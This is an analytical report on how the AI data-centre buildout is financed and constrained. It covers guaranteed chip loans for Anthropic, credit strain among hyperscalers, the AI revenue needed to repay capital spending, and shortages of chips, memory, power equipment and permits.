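| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

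If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If the full $34.5 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of the proceeds and another $10 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders would recover nothing. At a sale price of $32 billion, Broadcom would owe nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom's reported maximum liability is $29 billion, so the A lenders could lose money only if the chips were nearly worthless.

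Interest on the A2 tranche would cost up to $660 million more a year at the B rate. The guarantee saves at most that amount, because part of the difference comes from A2 lenders accepting a lower rate in return for being repaid first.

The data centres have separate financing. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion, in loans of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion, to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

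At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf has committed to fund finishing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building under a ten-year lease when TeraWulf delivers it, and Google's guarantee takes effect only then. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The $3.2 billion loan still carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to possible construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

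Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' compute. Lenders accepted a young company's promise to pay, and $4.5 billion of the chip debt had no guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Anthropic deals are good evidence that loans of tens of billions of dollars are possible, but weaker evidence that the larger plan can be financed. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would need up to $690 billion of debt. The five hyperscalers together had about $700 billion of debt in mid-2026. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of each loan, its maximum liability would approach $580 billion, less whatever customers had already repaid. If it didn't, lenders would have to accept much more risk or other companies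 would have to provide the guarantee.

### Signs of strain

Conditions became harder in the autumn, after Epoch AI published its analysis in August. Alphabet's shares fell after its October results, erasing more than $500 billion of market value in a day, according to Asianet Newsable. Amazon's shares fell by 7% in after-hours trading, which *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) linked partly to worries about how much cash the company was using. Shares in Microsoft, which had a large surplus, rose by 2.6%. The contrast suggests that investors now care about free cash flow, although Amazon's and Alphabet's revenues had also disappointed them.

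Money was clearly available to Meta, as investor demand let it increase its ordinary share sale from $22.5 billion to $25 billion. But Meta chose to sell shares while it still held $82 billion in cash and securities and had a high credit rating. The cost of insuring its debt against default had also reached a record high.

Elon Musk said in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from other businesses. His company SpaceX builds AI data centres and has leased out some capacity, so it competes with some of these companies. SpaceX had just arranged about $40 billion of chip financing, which Musk attributed to its investment-grade rating and its satellite and launch revenue. Other evidence supports a milder version of his claim. CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist AI cloud companies, came under financial stress that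 autumn. The Bank of England found that some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre deals, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

Oracle may be the first hyperscaler to reach a financing limit. It raised $48 billion in debt and shares in its last fiscal year, but in October it promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030. It also expects its capital spending to peak in this fiscal year and the next.

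The Bank of England is concerned about how far trouble at one company could spread. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when suppliers fund their own customers. Nvidia, for example, invested $3 billion in Meta's share sale while Meta was planning to use more of Nvidia's chips. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its investment. Bloomberg reports that the hyperscalers' financial exposure exceeds $4 trillion, including commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets.

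The Bank does not predict such a collapse. Leading share indices had fallen by about 4–6% over three months because of worries about AI companies, with little effect on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

### How a financing limit would act

Higher interest rates could gradually slow the buildout. Government bond yields in several advanced economies are already near their highest in two decades, and the Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be adding to the pressure on rates.

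Higher interest rates add less to the cost of chips than of buildings, because chips are paid off over fewer years. If a borrower repays a loan in equal yearly instalments over five years, raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5% increases each payment by about 8%, because most of the payment goes towards the original loan. Over 20 years, the same change increases each payment by 24%. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of the hyperscalers' capex in 2026, so even a large rise in rates would add only moderately to the total cost. A rise would stop the least profitable projects first, and most of the others would continue.

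A refusal to lend would take effect much faster. A company whose loans fall due before its data centres have earned back their cost has to borrow again to repay the old debt. If no one will lend, it has to sell assets, find a buyer for the whole business or default, even if its data centres are full. The five-year chip loan to AI XPV Platform largely avoids this problem because Anthropic's lease payments gradually repay it. Companies that depend on frequent new borrowing are more exposed.

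One default could make the next more likely. Lenders that seized chips would try to sell them while other owners were also selling, reducing the value of the collateral behind similar loans. Guarantors could face claims from several projects just as their own sales were falling. The hyperscalers with strong balance sheets could keep building from operating cash flow, though at a slower pace, and might buy the failed companies' chips and sites cheaply. Specialist cloud companies and frontier developers would have to cut back much sooner because they depend more on borrowed money.

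## Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Lenders and shareholders will keep paying for data centres only as long as they expect revenue from customers to repay them. The revenue needed depends on the return investors require, how long the equipment lasts, and how much of each dollar of sales is left after running costs.

### The revenue that one year of spending needs

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centres in one year, with 60% going on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. That total is close to reality, since Goldman Sachs estimates worldwide AI capex at $1.019 trillion in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026* (2026). If investors require a return of r a year, an asset that costs C and lasts n years must bring in the same amount every year:

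yearly income = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

To earn a 10% return, the $600 billion of chips must bring in $158 billion a year for five years, and the $400 billion of buildings and power equipment $47 billion a year for twenty. These figures come from the formula banks use to set mortgage payments. The total left after running costs such as electricity and staff must therefore be about $205 billion a year. If running costs take half of revenue (a 50% cash margin), customers must pay about $410 billion a year.

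| Chip life | Income needed after running costs | Revenue at a 30% margin | Revenue at a 50% margin | Revenue at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $288 billion | $960 billion | $580 billion | $410 billion |
| 5 years | $205 billion | $680 billion | $410 billion | $290 billion |
| 7 years | $170 billion | $570 billion | $340 billion | $240 billion |

The required revenue depends most on the margin. Cutting the margin from 50% to 30% increases required revenue by two-thirds, while cutting chip life from five years to three increases it by about 40%, and raising the required return from 10% to 15% increases it by only 18%.

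### Double counting and the margin

The margin is hard to estimate because several companies handle the money before it reaches the owner of the chips. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If a business pays Anthropic $100, roughly $55 goes to cloud companies and other suppliers, which also count it as revenue. Adding the two gives $155 of AI revenue, although the customer paid only $100. Only spending by final customers, the people and businesses that use AI rather than resell it, can repay what all these companies have spent.

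Investors can cover the gap between AI developers' revenue and their spending for a while. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent 201% of its revenue on compute. OpenAI is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Some of the AI revenue that cloud companies now report is therefore money that investors put into AI developers.

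Goldman has published two estimates of required revenue that seem contradictory because they count different companies' revenue. Eric Sheridan's team estimated how much data-centre owners must receive to earn a 15% return on the roughly $1.73 trillion that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX will spend in 2026 and 2027. The team spreads the cost of computing equipment over five years and of land and buildings over fifteen, which gives $276 billion of depreciation a year. Adding $164 billion of operating profit and some $34 billion of running costs brings the required revenue to about $475 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion from 2028 to 2030. Running costs are only about 7% of that revenue, so the owners' cash margin exceeds 90%.

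Goldman's equity strategists estimate that final customers must spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn the $300 billion a year they need, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs* (2026). About 30% of that spending would reach the hyperscalers and the rest would go to the companies that build the applications, so the 30% column of the table is a reasonable guide to a case where application makers earn good profits.

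Anthropic's accounts suggest that the share of revenue left to repay the investment is nearer 50%. If $55 of every $100 reaches the owners of the equipment and they spend 7% of that on running costs, about $51 remains. But paying the owners this much leaves almost nothing for Anthropic's shareholders. The company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

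### How long chips stay useful

Sheridan's team assumes chips last five years, while some sceptics argue for three because Nvidia brings out a new generation every year. On the team's figures, a three-year life would raise yearly depreciation from $276 billion to about $438 billion.

Once newer chips do the same work for less, the owner of an older chip has to lower its rent, and eventually the rent no longer covers the electricity or justifies the space, even if the chip still works. The table above is based on the optimistic assumption that income stays constant over a chip's life. If rents fell as fast as price-performance has been rising, by a factor of 1.49 a year, a chip in its fifth year would earn about a fifth of its first-year rent. To return 10% a year over five years, $600 billion of chips would then need to bring in about $281 billion in the first year instead of $158 billion.

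When compute is scarce, though, owners can keep charging good prices for old chips, which remain useful for running smaller models. A chip's useful life therefore depends largely on demand, and a fall in demand would both reduce owners' sales and make their chips lose value sooner. Long leases, like the five-year one behind Anthropic's chip loan, shift that risk from the owner to the developer.

Depreciation assumptions can temporarily hide a shortfall in AI revenue. If a company spreads the cost of its chips over six years but they stay useful for only three, it reports profits that are too high at first and has to write off the remaining cost later.

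### What customers pay now

AI developers usually report a run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from a recent period. Anthropic calculates its run rate by scaling 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions up to a year. The rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put it at about $81 billion at the end of October.

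OpenAI started 2026 with annualized revenue of $21.4 billion, well ahead of Anthropic, according to The News' *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*. Its annualized revenue reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September and was still at that level at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

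Together the two run rates come to $131 billion, more than four times their level at the end of 2025. But run rates are unreliable. In the autumn investors believed that OpenAI's had reached $70 billion. They had added the 70% growth that the company told them about to an estimate of $40 billion for August, without allowing for differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Revenue over a full quarter is more reliable. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, and OpenAI's was $10 billion according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together these amount to $108 billion a year.

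Cloud revenue is growing more slowly than the developers' revenue, but from a much larger base. At Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle combined, it rose by 48% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% in 2024. Much of it comes from ordinary computing services. Some comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, so adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count the same dollars twice. The developers' figures also exclude some money that final customers spend because of AI. If better models help Meta sell more advertising, nobody reports the increase as AI revenue.

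The two developers' combined run rates cover about a third of the $410 billion in revenue needed to repay one year's spending. This gap is less alarming given that many of the chips and buildings that companies paid for in 2026 are not yet in use. Revenue has to reach $410 billion by about 2028, and at 2026's growth rate the two developers would pass that before the end of 2027.

### The case that revenue will catch up

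Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. The customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even though some have left. The growth is also spread across many customers. More than 11,900 each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from about 950 a year before.

Owners of data centres also appear to earn enough at today's prices. Morgan Stanley assumes that renting out one gigawatt of AI chips brings in about $22.9 billion a year, roughly twice what Sheridan's team says is needed for a 15% return. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had about $1.7 trillion of outstanding cloud orders in mid-2026, and the revenue they need from 2028 to 2030 equals 59% of that. But a large part of these orders comes from a few AI developers that must raise more money to pay for them, so payment partly depends on the same uncertain revenue.

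A shortage of computing power is the strongest reason for optimism that AI revenue can repay the spending. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, with the demand for them. Epoch AI estimated supply by assuming that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model. It calculated how long the chips would take to process each request and to move the necessary data through memory, then corrected the results with 111 real test runs.

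The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as requests in long coding sessions can. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and in a count across all providers by the publication Exponential View. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure is more than the chips could supply for the longest requests. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, the owners of compute can charge more, and old chips stay valuable.

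These measures of demand are weak, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The counts mix large models with small ones, and prices changed during the period. A free Google search summary counts the same as work that a company pays for. Token use can therefore grow tenfold while revenue grows much more slowly. Goldman also forecasts far slower growth in token use, a 24-fold rise between 2026 and 2030, according to Business Today's *AI agents are coming for every day tasks*. That is about 2.2-fold a year, slower than Epoch AI's estimate for supply. The 2026 shortage is good evidence that the chips already installed will repay their cost, but weak evidence that those installed in 2029 will.

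### What the investment implies about productivity

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to make sense.

In their model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. If AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much equipment. Wachter and Wachter take the five hyperscalers' $155 billion of capex in 2022 as normal spending that only replaced worn-out equipment. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the stock at that time was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the companies will have spent about $2,452 billion. Part of this replaces old equipment, and the rest enlarges the stock. If m is the factor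 by which productivity rose, then:

m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The required return cancels out of the formula because it is the same before and after. Chip life has a modest effect. The formula gives about 3.0 if equipment lasts three years and 2.3 if it lasts six. The gain applies only to the AI sector, whose output would rise from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion a year. Output across the whole economy would be about 5% higher by 2030.

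This estimate assumes that companies are not destroying value, so it measures what managers must believe and can't show that the spending will pay off. Wachter and Wachter say that the belief could be wrong if managers share the same excessive optimism, or if each company invests as though it will win a market that only one of them can win. The estimate also relies on a projection of $1,090 billion for 2027, which no company had confirmed.

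In their model, if AI makes no further leap in productivity, the sector only has to replace old equipment after 2030, and investment settles at $441 billion a year, well below its 2026 level. Another leap of the same size would support about $1.2 trillion a year. Even keeping spending at today's rate therefore depends on AI becoming much more productive again.

### Reasons for doubt

Studies that add up the tasks AI can perform find far smaller gains. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Newer studies of this kind also find gains well below what the investment implies. AI revenues could still be large, since a company can pay for AI with what it saves on wages, but small productivity gains make it harder to explain why customers would keep multiplying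 their spending. Acemoglu's estimate predates the coding agents that now bring in much of AI revenue, so it deserves less weight than current sales.

Growth has already become less steady. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its coding agent and other products is nearing saturation. A compute shortage could also have held sales back, since Anthropic had cut usage quotas at busy hours earlier in the year. Its run rate grew by another $10 billion in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That growth fits a shortage better than saturation. OpenAI's two flat months are harder to dismiss as a sign of weak demand, although the poor reception of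 one model, GPT-6.2, explains much of the stall.

Falling prices are another risk. OpenAI has cut prices on some models to compete with cheaper rivals, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Lower prices can attract enough extra use to raise revenue, but each sale leaves less to pay for the chips. Anthropic spent a slightly larger share of its revenue on compute in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, or about 58% of revenue.

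Five customers also provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Many customers can reduce their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, but Anthropic must pay for some of its compute whether it uses it or not. It has committed to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and about as much again afterwards. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The two companies' commitments up to then average roughly $280 billion a year, over twice their current combined revenue.

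Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a small error in forecasting growth can bankrupt a buyer of compute, because it must order years ahead while revenue compounds. A developer that earns $100 billion a year and expects revenue to triple in each of the next two years would plan for $900 billion and, at Anthropic's ratio, order $495 billion of compute. If revenue only doubles each year, it reaches $400 billion, which doesn't cover the compute bill. A cautious developer that orders enough compute for revenue to double each year would survive, but it would have to turn customers away if demand tripled.

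Anthropic and OpenAI both have savings that could cover a bad year, but these are small compared with their commitments. Anthropic held about $132 billion at the end of June and raised another $107 billion in November. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September.

### Which growth rates would be enough

How fast revenue must grow depends on future spending, because each year's data centres add to the amount that revenue has to repay. The table below starts with $1 trillion of spending in 2026 and applies the earlier assumptions of a five-year chip life, a 10% return and a 50% margin. New equipment starts earning the year after companies pay for it. The lower rows assume that final customers spend $200 billion a year on AI at the end of 2026, which is the sum of the two developers' run rates and about $70 billion for all other sellers.

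| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed if spending grows by 70% a year | $0.41 trillion | $1.11 trillion | $2.29 trillion | $4.31 trillion |
| Revenue needed if spending grows by 20% a year | $0.41 trillion | $0.90 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $2.20 trillion |
| Revenue needed if spending stays constant | $0.41 trillion | $0.82 trillion | $1.23 trillion | $1.64 trillion |
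| Revenue if it grows by 50% a year | $0.30 trillion | $0.45 trillion | $0.68 trillion | $1.01 trillion |
| Revenue if it doubles every year | $0.40 trillion | $0.80 trillion | $1.60 trillion | $3.20 trillion |

If AI revenue grew by 50% a year, it would not repay constant spending by 2030, or even spending that shrank by 10% a year, which would require revenue of $1.41 trillion by then. Revenue that doubled every year would roughly support spending that stayed constant or grew by 20% a year. To justify 70% annual growth in spending, revenue would have to double in 2027, rise 2.7-fold in 2028 and then about double in each of the next two years. At a 30% margin, the required revenue would be two-thirds higher in every case.

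AI revenue looks likely to double in 2027. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple that year, to $105 billion, and Anthropic's would more than quadruple in a year if it kept growing at its third-quarter pace. If AI revenue kept doubling every year, customers would have to spend $1.6 trillion a year on AI by 2029, more than the $1.5 trillion that the world spends on all software in 2026. That is conceivable if AI takes over work that companies now pay people to do, and it would be enough to keep data-centre spending at or somewhat above its present level. For data-centre spending to continue growing 70% a year, AI revenue would have to reach $4.3 trillion in 2030, about 3.5% of everything the world produced in 2026.

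## Limits from chips, electricity and construction time

Data-centre spending adds compute only if suppliers can deliver chips and electricity and developers can get permission to build. In 2025 the best-documented shortages were of transformers and gas turbines, the heavy equipment that brings power to a site. Buyers of both still wait years, and in 2026 chips and memory also became scarce. New factories for all of these take years to open, and until they do, extra spending can raise prices without adding much compute.

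### Chips, memory and packaging

TSMC makes AI chips for companies including Nvidia and Broadcom. In *Broadcom sounds the alarm as chip demand is pushing TSMC to its limits*, Jacobs quotes a Broadcom manager who would have called TSMC's capacity effectively infinite a few years ago but now calls it a bottleneck for 2026. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* reports that TSMC turned down both Nvidia and Broadcom when they asked for more chips early in the year. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said its most advanced production lines could meet only a third of demand. That probably overstates the gap, since customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need. But Wei later told shareholders that supply would fall short for "several years" even with TSMC's new factories in Arizona, according to *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for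 ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns* in Financial Express.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, says the wider memory shortage could last through 2030, and customers have already reserved more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

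Advanced packaging then joins processors and memory into one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. In 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said that packaging, not chip production, was the bottleneck, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC*. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in 18 months. Three years later TSMC is considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and the coming Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

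Estimates of how long TSMC will take to double its packaging capacity vary from about one year to two years. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates that monthly capacity will rise from 106,000 wafers in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

### Electricity

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that power plants can feed the grid and data centres can draw from it. The average wait for one rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. By mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants to the grid, and Power Magazine put that year's shortage of power transformers at 30%.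 In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

Developers can avoid the grid by generating their own power, but gas turbines are scarce too. The average wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, and some large turbines now take more than five years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months. Buyers pay Siemens Energy 10–15% of a turbine's price to hold a place in its queue for about six months, according to Bloomberg. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027 as new factories open.

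Connecting to the grid can take longer still. Morgan Stanley estimates that the wait is five to seven years in some American regions, and that data centres in the United States will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028 unless developers find faster sources (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*). The queues exaggerate demand, though. Texas alone has more than 474 gigawatts of pending connection requests, about 90% of them for data centres, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of all AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts. Most of the Texan projects will probably never be built.

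High prices for power equipment do little to deter data-centre developers. Turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months, which adds $1 billion to a one-gigawatt site that costs $35–49 billion with its chips. If a gigawatt of AI chips rents for $22.9 billion a year, as Morgan Stanley assumes, the increase equals less than three weeks' rent. Developers can therefore outbid most other buyers, so part of the shortage falls on utilities and factories. Sellers may limit this by reserving capacity for other buyers. Siemens Energy has kept some for its traditional customers so that it doesn't depend on data centres alone.

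A developer that can't get a grid connection can use fuel cells, build beside a nuclear plant or convert a former Bitcoin mine that already has power. Buyers have far fewer substitutes for TSMC's chips and packaging. Worldwide, chips and memory now look like the harder limit, although electricity supply can still determine where companies build and delay individual sites.

### Permits, local opposition and labour

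Morgan Stanley warned in August 2026 that "capital alone no longer clears a site" because American communities increasingly object to data centres. Residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland.

Data Center Watch, a group that tracks opposition to data centres, covered two years of disputes in its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The pace then rose sharply, and in the second quarter of 2025 alone the group identified 20 delayed or cancelled projects worth about $100 billion, according to S&P Global. Egan, in IIR News Intelligence, reports an estimate of at least $156 billion for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, by which time active opposition groups had increased from 396 to 833.

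The last two estimates add up to $286 billion over 15 months, compared with the five hyperscalers' total capex of $379 billion in 2025. But project values cover several years of spending, the same project can appear in both periods, and a delayed project may still go ahead. The sum therefore measures how much investment has met resistance, and the computing lost is probably worth much less.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). At least six places banned construction outright, and one Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026). Other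 measures require public hearings, according to Javaid's *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures* (2026).

The most common limit was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. The computing equipment at the largest AI site draws about 40 times as much, so these caps rule out the campuses that frontier developers want. But they apply only in the places that voted for them, and state law often protects projects already approved. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect a national ban. Opposition is more likely to push developers towards smaller sites, places with less opposition and other countries than to stop the buildout, but each move takes time.

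The effect of labour shortages is harder to measure. Participants at a gas-turbine workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory listed shortages of workers in precision casting, coatings and repair engineering as a long-term problem. Building turbine factories faster would not by itself solve this problem.

### The lead-time argument

Edelman and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute. They reasoned that scaling compute a thousandfold would cost at least a thousand times more, and that investors can't know in advance what it would earn. Investors are therefore likely to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns from one step before paying for the next.

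The more chips a company wants, the longer it takes to get them running. It can rent a few thousand within days, but it may have to wait for a new building to house hundreds of thousands, and for new chip factories to supply tens of millions.

| What a company must do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
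| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They apply this to OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They estimate that longer lead times would delay this by about five years, to around 2035, and reduce average growth from 120% a year to about 50%. The delay is more than two years, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, because the delays accumulate as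 compute grows.

The one-year figure is uncertain, and Edelman and Ho's article isn't consistent about it. Near the end, they say lead times might increase by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase. If the total delay shrank in proportion, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2033 with an eight-month increase and around 2032 with a four-month increase.

The argument concerns a developer's total compute. The developer's largest training run could keep growing for longer if training got a larger share of the chips, leaving fewer for experiments. Edelman and Ho thought developers could still increase training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way.

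Edelman and Ho also give reasons why the slowdown might be smaller. Investors might not need to wait for a product to reach customers if better tests could predict its economic value. Companies can shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have funding, and a government with enough money and political will could speed up construction. Robots and AI-designed projects might eventually help too. But Edelman and Ho left out the time needed to train workers, which could make the slowdown worse.

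### What companies have built since 2025

Construction has so far gone faster than the lead-time argument suggests. Epoch AI (2025) found in November 2025 that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Edelman and Ho had cited Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as a four- to five-year project that would finish in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to reach its full planned size in 2028 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026. By November it had about 0.8 gigawatts for computing equipment, or roughly 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads, which is close to the plan.

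Epoch AI also tracks the computing capacity of the largest single site, using satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical capacity has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because newer chips do more computing with each unit of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at about 40% a year, which accounts for the difference.

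Plans for the next two years hint at a slowdown. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, it would exceed 3,000 megawatts by the second quarter of 2028. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 megawatts by then. This is weak evidence, because Epoch AI's power estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4 and a company could still start or enlarge another site in time.

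Investors have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho assumed. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend more than ten times their combined yearly revenue on compute by the end of the decade, without waiting to see what each tenfold expansion would earn.

The argument has held up better on chip factories than on data centres, which were quick to build. TSMC expects chip shortages to last for years. If a new advanced factory takes four to five years, one that TSMC approves in late 2026 will add little supply before 2030 or 2031. It is too early to test the trillion-dollar forecast, but limited chip supply could still cause the slowdown that data-centre construction has not.

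The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more optimistic about the largest training runs, concluding that neither energy nor chips are likely to prevent growth at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. It estimates that these runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power in 2030 and that the United States can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts, partly by connecting data centres in different regions. Chip production could allow training runs with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030, ten times what the current trend requires.

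That conclusion can hold even during serious shortages, because one developer can keep enlarging its training runs by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. The report is also from February 2026, before SK Hynix warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030.

### How scarcity raises prices

When factories are running at full capacity, companies that want more equipment have to outbid one another. If a company increases its budget by 50% while equipment prices rise by 20%, it gets only 25% more equipment. If prices also rise by 50%, it gets no more than before. UBS's September forecast, in which memory accounts for all of the growth in AI capex in 2027, is an extreme case.

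Memory makers have made very large profits. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.1 billion on revenue of $78.1 billion, a margin of about 80%. It plans to spend at least $30 billion on new capacity in the whole year, a minimum equal to about half of that quarter's operating profit. In *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, Wood Mackenzie found that transformer makers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled.

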